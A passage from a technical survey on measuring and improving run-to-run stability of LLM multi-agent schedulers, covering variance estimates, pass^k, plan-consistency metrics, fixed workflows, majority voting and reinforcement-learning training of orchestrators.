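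They illustrate the difference by simulating 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, whose success rates they drew evenly between 0 and 1. The mean score was 48.3%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 independent tasks gives a standard error of 2.5 points, which is far too low. Mustahsan and colleagues print the same mistaken formula, although the intervals in their results are correct. Miller's remedy is to average the runs of each query and calculate the standard error from those averages, counting each as one observation.

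For pass^k, recall that the counting method averages over every group of $k$ runs out of the $R$ available. Two such groups usually have some runs in common, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Adding up over the number of shared runs, $j$, gives the variance of the estimate for one query:

$$\text{Var}\big(\widehat{\text{pass}^k}\big)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{\binom{k}{j}\binom{R-k}{k-j}}{\binom{R}{k}}\left(p^{2k-j}-p^{2k}\right).$$

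If the canal system's true success rate is 0.7, its pass^5 is 0.168. With ten runs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.21, which is larger than pass^5 itself. The earlier estimate of 0.083 was therefore almost useless for that one query. Even 100 runs would leave an error of about 0.06. A benchmark average is more precise, because averaging over 100 such queries with ten runs each reduces the error from run noise to 0.02. The variation in $p^k$ between queries adds to that error.

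Because $p$ is unknown, Milletarì and Kundu substitute the observed success rate. When every run has succeeded, this gives a standard error of 0, but they warn that this doesn't prove the system will always succeed.

Their worked example uses ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test of 507 business tasks in five settings. They compared a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, running as a single agent, before and after further training by reinforcement learning. The variances in the table are approximations derived from the published means and standard errors.

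| Setting | Success rate before | Success rate after | Within-query variance before | Within-query variance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking | 53.4% | 62.7% | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% | 56.5% | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Consulting | 45.7% | 54.5% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Retail | 64.0% | 67.9% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Banking support | 47.9% | 62.4% | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Success rose and run-to-run variance fell in every setting. The two models had nearly the same pass@20, but pass^k was higher after training. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, and didn't enable it to solve many new ones. The success rate fell on 126 of the 507 tasks, though part of that is noise.

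The published standard errors of the gains, 0.8 to 1.2 points, are about what run noise alone would produce with 20 runs of each task, so they seem to apply only to these 507 tasks and not to new ones. A cautious standard error for new tasks, which ignores the benefit of pairing, would be 4.5 points for banking and 5.9 for retail. The banking gain of 14.5 points is more than three times its error, but the retail gain of 3.9 points is smaller than its error and might not hold on new tasks.

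### Steady totals, unsteady tasks

*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 32 scientific programs to speed up. A task's score is the share of running time the agent saves, or 0 if the new program gives wrong results. On the first version of the benchmark, eight agents attempted every task three times. Their total scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points over the three rounds, while an agent's score on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average.

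As in the benchmarks described earlier, averaging hides most of the variation between runs on single tasks. With 32 independent tasks, ten-point swings on each task become a swing of about 1.8 points in the average. The ranking was also fairly steady, with the same agent first in every round, although its score went from 34.6 to 32.7 to 40.2. *SWE-agent* (2024) found the same pattern in software repair. Six runs of one agent all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks in at least one run.

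The way the three attempts are combined also affects the results. Liu and colleagues' main results for these eight agents use the median of the three scores on each task. The weakest agent, Hy3, gets 9.8% this way, lower than its score in any of the three rounds (11.2%, 12.1% and 12.2%). If an agent succeeds at a task only once in three tries, the success doesn't count towards its median score, so an erratic agent can look like a consistently bad one.

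On the current version, Liu and colleagues separated the agent's variation from the grader's. They kept the programs that GPT-6 Astra had written in three runs unchanged and scored them all twice more. The total score had a standard deviation of 1.5 points from rescoring alone, compared with 2.5 for fresh runs. About a third of the variance therefore came from timing and checking the programs, though an estimate from three runs is very rough.

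Liu and colleagues also compared 16 agents by resampling the 32 tasks, which separated only 64 of the 120 pairs. The resulting intervals cover both variation between tasks and run noise, as long as the noise on one task is independent of the noise on another, because each task's score comes from a single run and already contains that run's noise. Liu and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic when they say that the intervals leave out run noise.

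### Stability on queries the system has not met

The two-level model assumes that nobody used the test queries to build the system. If a developer trains or selects a scheduler on some queries, its stability on those queries is likely to overstate its stability on new ones.

Part of the reason is luck in the selection. If 20 versions of a scheduler were equally stable, each with a 60% chance of giving the same outcome in all five runs of a query, the best of them would show about 69% on 100 queries just by chance. It would fall back to 60% when run again on the same queries. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) has this problem with a router, a scheduler that sends each query to one of several models. Between two runs, 5.4% of the individual results changed. The chosen routing policy beat the best single model by 5.8% of the queries, but the selection rule favoured policies that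 were right in both of those runs. The margin and the noise level it has to exceed therefore come from the same two runs.

Training can also make a scheduler more stable on queries like those it practised on than on others. After training on many questions about canals, it may call the checker in 99% of runs on a similar question but in only about half of runs on a question about treaties. Some kinds of task are also less stable to begin with. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, results varied most on complex tasks that involve several applications and least on simple operations in one. If a scheduler were tuned on simple operations, its results on them would probably overstate its stability on complex tasks.

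A developer can tell these causes apart by measuring stability four times.

| What to run | What a drop from the row above suggests |
|---|---|
| The runs that guided training | (starting point) |
| Fresh runs of the training queries | Luck in the selection |
| New queries of familiar types | Tailoring to the training queries |
| New types of query | Dependence on the type of task |

The held-out queries must be set aside before any tuning, and near-copies of a query must stay on the same side of the split. To estimate average stability, it is better to run many held-out queries a few times each than to run a few of them many times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) suggests running a small pilot to estimate the variances, then using them to predict the error for other numbers of queries and runs.

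How precisely we can predict stability on new types of query depends on how many types we have tested. Related queries tend to succeed or fail together, so we may learn little more from a thousand questions about one topic than from a handful. Miller's example is DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage makes the standard error of a DROP score three times as large.

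Most benchmarks have only a few types. With five, a developer can train on four and test on the fifth, holding out each type in turn, but the result will still be imprecise. ThinkingBox's five gains average 9.0 points, and if its settings were a random sample of business settings, the gain in a sixth could plausibly range from −2 to 20 points. That range allows for the small sample. The usual normal approximation would give a narrower one, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against that approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items.

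### Plans that change when the query is reworded

Some researchers test unseen wordings instead of unseen queries. This measures robustness, not stability, but the best-developed attempt to make plans consistent takes this approach, and it includes a small test that repeats identical inputs.

*RobustFlow* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies schedulers that write the whole plan before any agent acts. The researchers made five variants of each of 1,255 tasks in programming, mathematics and question answering: one with an extra requirement, one paraphrase, and three with light, moderate or heavy noise, meaning random changes to the words.

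To compare two plans, they match steps whose descriptions have similar embeddings. If the plans have $a$ and $b$ steps, and $l$ is the largest number of matched steps that appear in the same order in both, the *node score* is $2l/(a+b)$. The *graph score* looks at pairs of steps in which one depends on the other, directly or through steps in between. If $\mathcal R_1$ and $\mathcal R_2$ are the sets of such pairs, it is

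$$\frac{2\,|\mathcal R_1\cap\mathcal R_2|}{|\mathcal R_1|+|\mathcal R_2|}.$$

If the checker is dropped from the sequence searcher, solver, checker when a canal query is reworded, the node score is 0.8. The graph score is 0.5, because only one of the original three dependencies is left.

The table shows the published averages of the two scores. AFlow searches for one plan for a whole family of tasks, ScoreFlow writes a new plan for each query, and RobustFlow is the researchers' own system.

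| Change to the query | AFlow | ScoreFlow | RobustFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Extra requirement | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Light noise | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Moderate noise | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Heavy noise | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

The top row comes closest to testing stability, because the wording stays the same and the scores are averages over ten runs at temperature 0. Even in that row, AFlow and ScoreFlow score well below 1.

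The two older systems fail in different ways. ScoreFlow follows the surface wording of the query, so its plans drift further as the noise increases. AFlow's plans are more alike under heavy noise than when the query is unchanged. Xu and colleagues attribute this to AFlow no longer responding to the details of a garbled query and falling back on a generic plan. A high similarity score can therefore indicate a failure.

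RobustFlow's training has two stages. In the first, a language model learns to write the same reference plan for every variant of a task. In the second, the model writes several plans for each variant, and the training procedure pools them and picks a winner:

$$w^+=\arg\max_w\left(s(w)+\lambda\,\frac{v(w)}{|\mathcal Y|}\right).$$

Here $s(w)$ is how well plan $w$ performs when agents carry it out, $v(w)$ is how many times it appears in the pool, and $|\mathcal Y|$ is the size of the pool. The score ranks plans by performance first, and the weight $\lambda$ makes frequency a tie-breaker. Training then makes the highest-ranked plan more likely, and lower-ranked plans less likely, for every variant of the task. The pool contains repeated samples for each wording of the task, so training probably also reduces variation between runs of the same wording, as the top row of the table suggests.

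An experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, shows the difficulty that the frequency term and the shared winner must overcome. Each row gives the result of a different training recipe.

| Training | Node score | Graph score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.58 | 71.3% |
| First stage only | 0.66 | 0.66 | 83.9% |
| First stage, then preference for better-performing plans | 0.49 | 0.53 | 86.8% |
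| First stage, then RobustFlow's second stage | 0.88 | 0.85 | 81.9% |

Training on performance alone gave the highest solve rate but made the plans less alike than before training. RobustFlow's second stage made them far more alike, with a solve rate 4.9 points lower than performance-only training. This is one experiment on one benchmark, but it suggests that a correctness reward won't necessarily make a scheduler's plans consistent. In the wider comparison, RobustFlow's task performance was 6.9 points below that of the best competing system.

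RobustFlow also did well on two kinds of rewording that were absent from its training. It averaged 0.79 on deliberately difficult paraphrases and 0.96 on changes of format, compared with 0.25 and 0.68 for ScoreFlow. These tests used new wordings of question-answering tasks, not new types of task, so they are only partial evidence of stability on unseen queries.

RobustFlow's scores can penalize a plan for changing when it should, since an extra requirement may call for an extra step. Matching steps by embedding can also go wrong. In *WORKFLOWPERTURB*, Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) paraphrased the step descriptions in thousands of plans without changing the steps or their order. A related graph score should have stayed at 1, but when they reworded half of the steps, it fell below 1 in 59% of the plans and went as low as 0.27. Neither of RobustFlow's scores measures whether the final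 answers agree.

Kanda and colleagues encountered the problem in a Microsoft system that some of them helped to run. Several language-model agents turn a troubleshooting guide into a plan for handling one type of incident, and they found that repeating a request often produced a substantially different plan. The agents write the plan once, an engineer approves it, and the same plan is then used for every incident of that type.

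## How much of the variation the scheduler controls

Approving one plan and reusing it, as that Microsoft system does, stops the plan from changing between runs, but the agents that carry it out can still give different results each time. To see how much run-to-run variation a scheduler can control, we need to separate the variation caused by switching plans from the variation that remains under a fixed plan.

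### Within plans and between plans

Let $Y$ be 1 if a run of a given query succeeds and 0 if it fails. The *law of total variance* splits the variance of $Y$ into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y)=\mathbb E\big[\text{Var}(Y\mid\text{plan})\big]+\text{Var}\big(\mathbb E[Y\mid\text{plan}]\big).$$

The first part is the average variance within a plan, and the second is the variance between the plans' success rates. Suppose the canal system's scheduler chooses between plan A, which includes the checker and succeeds 90% of the time, and plan B, which skips it and succeeds 50% of the time. If it picks each plan half the time, the system succeeds in 70% of runs, and the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The variance is 0.09 within plan A and 0.25 within plan B, so the within-plan part is their average, 0.17. Each plan's success rate is 0.2 from the overall average, so the between-plan part is 0.2²,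 or 0.04.

| Scheduler's choice | Success rate | Within plans | Between plans | Total variance | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B at random on each run | 70% | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Always B | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Always A | 90% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.59 |

Always choosing B removes the between-plan variance, but the total variance rises because B's own results vary so much. Always choosing A cuts the total by 0.12, of which 0.04 comes from no longer switching plans and 0.08 from A being more dependable than the average plan. In this example, a scheduler gains more by choosing dependable plans than by choosing the same plan each time.

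Using the same plan for every run still has some value in itself. If a developer tossed a coin once to pick A or B for all runs, the expected success rate would stay at 70%, but the expected variance would fall to 0.17 and the expected pass^5 would rise from 0.17 to 0.31.

The split can be very different in other systems. If one plan always returned 45 and the other always returned 35, all the variance would lie between plans, and fixing the plan would remove it. If both plans succeeded 70% of the time, none of the variance would lie between plans.

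Measuring the split is harder when the scheduler chooses each call after reading the last result, because the plan then depends partly on random variation in the agents' results. In *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026), failed runs took more scheduling decisions than successful ones, averaging 4.5 versus 1.9 on the Six Fives puzzle and 9.4 versus 7.3 on Tower of London. The scheduler kept calling agents because no valid solution had appeared, so the long plans were largely a result of failure rather than its cause. Comparing long and short plans in ordinary logs would therefore wrongly attribute some of the agents' variation to the scheduler. A fair test fixes each plan in advance and runs it several times on the same query. None of the studies below does exactly this, but several provide partial evidence.

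### Where runs of a deployed system part ways

Gupta and colleagues ran a documentation assistant ten times on each of 739 questions. The assistant is a single agent, but it makes many of the decisions a scheduler makes, such as how many searches to launch and when to stop. It found the right page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions and in every run for 50.9%, and a single run found it for 61.5% on average. An answer can be correct even if it relies on another page, so these figures don't measure how often the assistant answered correctly.

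*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of web agents, expresses a success rate as the share of tasks that succeed at least once multiplied by the average success rate on those tasks. The documentation assistant found the right page at least once for 69.4% of the questions, and its average success rate on those questions was 89%. More stable planning could raise the 89%, but the assistant never found the right page for the other 30.6% of questions, which need a better plan.

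The next table shows where pairs of runs with non-equivalent answers first differed. It combines some of the published categories.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of 8,092 pairs |
|---|---|
| Number of parallel searches in the first round | 20.1% |
| One run took extra steps | 12.2% |
| Number of searches or type of tool in the second round | 7.0% |
| Tools or document collections loaded | 5.9% |
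| Wording of the searches | 16.8% |
| Reasoning text | 17.0% |
| Only the final answer | 18.0% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The top four rows are decisions that a scheduler might make, and they account for the first difference in 45% of the pairs of runs. The share of the variance that a scheduler controls could be higher or lower, because the table doesn't measure how much the answers differ, and the first difference may not be what changed the answer. Two runs that launched the same number of searches could still diverge at a later step. The percentages also depend on cut-offs for how similar two searches or two pieces of reasoning must be, and the researchers didn't try other cut-offs.

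Gupta and colleagues suggest making such decisions fixed functions of the question, but they haven't tested whether this would help. *ORCH* (2026) gives examples of such rules, including sending every mathematics question to the same agent and calling a checker whenever verification fails.

Taking decisions away from the agent may also make the answers worse. Gupta and colleagues compared the assistant with a simpler system that searches once and then answers. Both found the right page about equally often, but a language-model judge rated the assistant's answers 97.0% for comprehensiveness, compared with 74.4% for the simpler system. However, the retrieved documents supported only 82.9% of the assistant's claims, compared with 95.7% of the simpler system's. The researchers give no stability figures for the simpler system, so the comparison doesn't show whether a fixed plan makes answers more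 stable.

### Fixed and compiled workflows

*FLOWSCOUT* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that builds fixed workflows from records of past tasks. The program finds the usual order of tool calls, turns it into a graph of model and tool calls, and repeatedly edits the graph, keeping the version that scores best on a separate set of records. The researchers ran the finished workflows ten times on 50 queries in each of four domains: finance, sports, travel and weather. A language model scored each result between 0 and 1. For each query, the researchers calculated the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of its scores divided by their mean.

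On average, FlowScout's coefficient was 62.09% lower than that of ReAct, a single agent that decides each step as it goes. It was 27.90% lower than that of AFlow, which also uses a fixed workflow but has language models simulate the tools. This implies that AFlow's coefficient was about 47% lower than ReAct's. AFlow and ReAct had nearly the same average score (0.617 and 0.627), so accuracy doesn't explain the difference in their coefficients. The difference suggests that a fixed structure reduces variation, although AFlow also avoids any noise from real tools.

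The comparison with FlowScout is less reliable, because dividing the standard deviation by the mean makes systems with higher scores look more stable, and FlowScout averaged 0.738. After a rough correction for this, its standard deviation is about 55% below ReAct's but only 14% below AFlow's.

Some variation remains inside the workflow because model calls still interpret the query, choose a specific tool, fill in its inputs and write the answer, and tools sometimes fail. FlowScout took 22.8 seconds per query, twice as long as ReAct.

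*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes ARTIC, a compiler that turns procedures people have written in ordinary language into a series of steps, each with stated inputs and outputs. An ordinary Python script schedules the steps, and a separate agent carries out each one. The alternative is to give one agent the whole text to follow.

The researchers tested repeated runs on 25 medical cases that required assigning patients to the right care programme. Pass^10 was about 72% with the compiled workflow and 16% with the free text. From one run to ten, the success rate fell by 16 percentage points with the compiled workflow and 35 with the free text, which implies single-run rates of about 88% and 51%. So 37 points of the 56-point gap in pass^10 were already there with one run, and the other 19 came from the compiled workflow's smaller decline.

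Fixing the order of steps does not by itself ensure good results. The researchers also had a coding agent turn each procedure directly into a program with calls to language models. On the medical cases, these programs solved only 8% to 12%, depending on the model that carried out the steps, compared with 36% to 48% when the models followed the free text. This resembles consistently following a poor plan. ARTIC's own workflows did worse than free text in one of the 11 domains, warehouse inspection. With one model, Qwen3-235B, the compiled workflow solved 50% of the cases in that domain, compared with 80% for free text.

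Neither study isolates the effect of a fixed schedule. Both replaced a single agent with several model calls with narrower tasks, and in ARTIC each agent also reads much less text. These changes could make individual steps more dependable, which would reduce the within-plan variance.

A scheduler that writes the same plan every time may still control little of the variation if the agents are free to depart from that plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents kept to the structure of their declared plans in only 22–45% of runs. Programs that enforced the structure raised the success rate from 0.48 to 0.92 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and from 0.36 to 0.44 on a software-repair benchmark.

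### One workflow repeated, or a new one for each query

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* whether a scheduler needs to design a new workflow for every query. They compared ScoreFlow's per-query workflows with five runs of AFlow's best workflow and with AFlow's five best workflows. All figures in the table are percentages. "Any of five" is the share of queries that at least one of the five runs got right.

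| Benchmark | One workflow, five runs: average | One workflow, five runs: any of five | Five workflows: average | Five workflows: any of five | New workflow per query: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 90.0 | 92.5 | 89.8 | 93.9 | 91.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.8 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.2 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 | 97.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 82.8 | 83.4 | 79.8 | 87.0 | 84.4 |

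On all four benchmarks, writing a new workflow for each query gave an average score 1.1 to 1.6 points higher than repeating one good workflow. Wang and colleagues conclude that repetition can provide much of the benefit of writing new workflows, but they compare the repeated workflow's any-of-five score with the new workflows' average score. A system can benefit from any-of-five success only if it can recognise the correct answer among the five. On GSM8K and MATH, even the repeated workflow's any-of-five score was lower than the new workflows' average.

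In the table, the gap on MATH between the average and the any-of-five figure was 0.6 points when the best workflow ran five times and 7.2 points across five different workflows. Switching workflows therefore changed which problems were solved much more than repeating the best one did. This suggests that results on MATH vary substantially between plans, although the other four workflows may also be less stable on their own. The two gaps were closer in size on the other three benchmarks. The researchers didn't repeat the per-query method, so its stability here is unknown. In the RobustFlow tests described earlier, ScoreFlow's plans changed between runs of identical queries.

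### Entropy in the choice of agent

Researchers can use the same entropy formula as for answers to measure how uncertain the scheduler's next choice is, instead of comparing whole plans. A scheduler that calls the checker 80% of the time, returns to the searcher 15% of the time and stops 5% of the time has an entropy of 0.88 bits. High entropy doesn't necessarily make the result unstable, because the possible choices may lead to equally dependable plans.

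Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, model how this entropy changes over the steps of a task:

$$\bar H(t)=A e^{-\gamma t}\sin(\omega t+\phi)+\beta\ln(t+1)+H_0.$$

The first term describes an early search for the right agent that swings back and forth before settling. The second represents uncertainty that grows as the transcript gets longer, and $H_0$ is a constant. Zhu and colleagues base the equation on two analogies with physics. They assume that a scheduler's choices have momentum, like a ball rolling around the bottom of a bowl, and that added text spreads the scheduler's probabilities the way diffusion spreads a gas. They don't derive either assumption from how language models choose.

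They tested many models as schedulers on 679 generated tasks with seven agents available, and fitted the equation to six of the models. When they pooled all the models' choices, one agent received 67.7% of the calls at the first step, while the agent called most often at the sixth step received 21.6%.

This growing spread is not the same as run-to-run instability. For agent choice $E$ and query $Q$,

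$$H(E)=H(E\mid Q)+I(E;Q),$$

where $H(E\mid Q)$ is the average entropy for a single query and $I(E;Q)$ measures how much the choice depends on the query. If half the queries always go to the searcher and the other half always go to the solver, the pooled entropy is 1 bit even though the scheduler never varies on any query. Pooling different models adds the differences between them as well. Zhu and colleagues report no repeated runs of the same query, so their results don't show how much a scheduler's choices vary from run to run.

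The fitted curves aren't strong evidence for the two analogies either. The equation has six adjustable numbers and the main fits cover six steps, so almost any pattern could fit well if each step contributes one average entropy. Zhu and colleagues interpret the fitted value $A=8.4$ for GPT-4.1 as high initial entropy, but with seven agents the entropy can't exceed 2.81 bits.

One of their experiments does bear on how much the scheduler controls. When they replaced the agents' outputs with correct evidence, the fitted $A$ fell from 3.16 to 0.49. When they inserted errors, it rose to 9.85. The exact values may mean little, but the direction of the changes suggests that much of the spread in the scheduler's choices comes from the agents' outputs.

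In a separate analysis of four systems with GPT-4o as scheduler, Zhu and colleagues attributed about two-thirds of failures to the scheduler. This figure doesn't measure the scheduler's share of the variation, because a scheduler that makes the same bad decision every time causes failures without causing instability. Zhu and colleagues also note that the scheduler has to deal with the agents' mistakes, which partly explains why so many failures are attributed to it.

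### Voting as a plan

A scheduler can also run the same agents several times and return the most common answer. This is simply a more expensive plan. If each of three independent runs is right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

If each answer is correct with probability $p=0.8$, a majority vote over three independent answers is correct with probability 0.896, and the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.09. At $p=0.4$, voting lowers accuracy to 0.352, and the variance falls only from 0.24 to 0.23. If half the queries are of each kind, voting raises accuracy from 60% to only 62.4% and reduces the average variance by about a fifth, while using three times the compute.

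The formula assumes that a right answer needs at least two of the three votes. With many voters and several possible wrong answers, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows that a growing team of independent voters settles on the model's most common answer to each query, whether right or wrong. Suppose the right answer is 45, and a system returns 45 in 40% of runs, 35 in 35% and 55 in 25%. A vote over enough independent runs would return 45 almost every time. If the probabilities of 45 and 35 were swapped, the vote would be just as stable but almost always wrong.

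Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small open models in teams of up to 30. On GSM8K, a single run was right 34.3% of the time on average, and at least one of 30 runs was right 54.4% of the time. These scores are low partly because most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning. Voting achieved almost none of the possible improvement over a single run, and the theory predicted the accuracy of voting to within half a point on average.

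They describe the limit with an *effective team size*,

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs' success across all queries. When runs of a query are independent, $\rho$ equals the intraclass correlation from the previous section. With a value of 0.57, three votes count as 1.4 independent ones, and even an unlimited number count as only 1.75. The runs don't have to influence one another for this to happen. They tend to succeed or fail together because some queries are easy and others are hard.

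Runs can also be correlated on a single query, for example when all three open the same page and read 1904 as the opening year of the Panama Canal. Suppose that half the time all three runs share one result, which is right with probability 0.8, and the rest of the time they are independent. The majority is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.896 = 0.848, so half of the gain from voting disappears. Adding voters can't fully solve the problem because, as *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows, the variance of the share of correct votes approaches $p(1-p)\rho$, not zero, as the number of voters grows.

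How correlation between the votes affects stability depends on its source. If part of the query misleads every run in the same way, the vote is stable but wrong. If the search engine returns a bad page on some days and a good one on others, all three votes on a given day rely on the same page, and the system's answer still changes from day to day.

In an example from *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026), four parallel runs of a search agent began with identical searches, found the same wrong award number in another paper, and all failed. Across the benchmark, when all four runs failed on a question, their first searches tended to be very similar and their documents tended to overlap. Hard questions may cause both the similar searches and the failures, so this correlation doesn't prove that more varied searches would help.

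Votes from different models may not be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language-model judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and that its majority vote was 8 to 22 points less accurate than that of independent judges would have been. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

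Having agents revise their answers may be a better use of money than collecting more votes. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 26.5 points when agents read one other agent's answer before revising their own, and by 26.6 points when they read 29. Much of that gain probably came from the chance to reason before answering again, and the study doesn't report whether revision made the answers more stable.

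Voting helps on queries with a success rate above one half, but a scheduler can't identify those queries from the votes alone. For example, a two-to-one vote for 35 over 45 looks as convincing as the reverse.

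## How a scheduler is trained, and what a stability term adds to the reward

Developers supply the correct answers to the practice queries, so the training procedure can check which answer in a split vote is right, which a scheduler can't determine from the vote alone. The usual reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward affects stability even though it doesn't directly measure how much the results vary. Adding a stability term can help or do harm, depending on its exact form.

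### One round of training

Ke, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Orchestra*, train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model as a scheduler that writes the whole plan before any agent acts, which makes the GRPO loop easy to follow. The scheduler can call agents that reason step by step, debate, revise their own answers or search. The only information it receives about each agent is the agent's name and settings. A round of training has five steps.

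1. The scheduler samples a group of plans for one query. Ke and colleagues use groups of 32.
2. A program with fixed rules turns each plan into agent calls and executes it once.
3. Each run $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training procedure compares each reward with the rest of the group. The result is the plan's *advantage*,

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

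5. An update makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely.

The update maximizes the following quantity, averaged over all the tokens in all the plans:

$$\min\!\big(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_i\big)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}.$$

Here $r_{i,t}$ is the new probability of token $t$ in plan $i$ divided by the old one. Clipping removes any gain from moving this ratio more than $\epsilon$ away from 1. The last term penalizes the scheduler for differing from a reference version of itself.

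Suppose the scheduler samples eight plans for the canal query and six of them return 45. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each successful plan gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failed one gets −1.73. Because each plan runs only once, a plan that works 90% of the time will sometimes fail by chance, and the scheduler will then become less likely to produce it. Over many rounds, such accidents tend to average out. If all eight plans succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the scheduler learns nothing from the query in that round.

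### Three trained schedulers

Ke and colleagues ran every test question eight times, which is enough to calculate pass^k or the within-query variance, but they published only the average scores. Their scheduler got 66.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest, compared with 62.1% for the best single agent. The contest has only 30 questions, so the four-point lead could easily be due to chance. On GPQA, a set of science questions unlike the mostly mathematical training data, the scheduler got 65.2%, just below AFlow's 65.4%.

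On AIME, Ke and colleagues let the scheduler either answer by itself or call one agent. After 20 steps of correctness training, it called an agent every time, usually the one that debates or the one that revises its own answer. The decision to delegate therefore no longer varied from run to run, though the choice of agent still could.

Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, train a scheduler called Puppeteer that picks the next agent after seeing the results so far. They use REINFORCE, an older method that scales each update by the run's own reward instead of comparing it with a group. The reward at the last step $T$ is the quality of the answer, $r$, minus a charge for computation. Earlier steps inherit a slightly discounted share of it and pay their own charges:

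$$R_T=r-\lambda C_T,\qquad R_t=\gamma R_{t+1}-\lambda C_t.$$

With a pool of large models, the average score on four kinds of task rose from 0.689 early in training to 0.773 later. With small models it barely changed, from 0.627 to 0.632. Dang and colleagues tested the differences between methods for statistical significance, but they don't report how much repeated runs of the same query differ. They show one task where fewer paths with loops replaced several separate chains of agents, and they describe the later pattern as more stable. A single example from each stage can't show whether plans for the same query vary less.

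Penalizing computation can make the result less consistent even as it makes the plan more consistent. In the canal example, the plan with the checker succeeds 90% of the time and the plan without it 50%. If the penalty for calling the checker is more than 0.4 in reward, the best policy is to skip it every time. The plan then never changes, but the within-query variance of the result is 0.25, compared with 0.09 when the checker is always used.

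*TRINITY*, from Sakana AI, uses evolution instead of gradient descent to train a coordinator that picks a model and a role at each turn. The coordinator has fewer than 20,000 trainable parameters. Each iteration creates about 32 slightly altered versions of it, runs each version 16 times with a reward of 0 or 1, and blends the best-scoring versions into the starting point for the next iteration.

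Trinity was trained on four benchmarks and then tested on four others without further training. It beat all seven of its component models on three of the new benchmarks and tied for first on BigCodeBench, a programming test. Excluding MT-Bench, which uses a different scale, its average was 54.2, compared with 52.3 for the best component model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is evidence that a scheduler's accuracy can carry over to unseen tasks, but it doesn't show whether its stability does. On LiveCodeBench, another programming test, Trinity scored 86.2% with an error bar of 0.5 points, but a steady total score is weak evidence of stability on individual questions.

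| Scheduler | What it chooses | Reward | Main result | Evidence on repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAS-Orchestra (Ke and colleagues) | The whole plan at once | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 66.3% on AIME 2024; best single agent 62.1% | Average of eight runs, with no spread |
| Puppeteer (Dang and colleagues) | The next agent | Quality minus computing cost | Average score up from 0.689 to 0.773 with large models | Significance tests only |
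| Trinity (*TRINITY*) | The next model and its role | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | First or joint first on four unseen tasks | Error bar on one total score |

A scheduler can settle on one choice without finding a good one, as Trinity's tests of other training methods show. Random search often ended up overusing a single agent or role, and it scored 37.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 61.5% for evolution under the same output-length limits. REINFORCE still spread its choices almost evenly over the models at the end of training and scored 25.3%.

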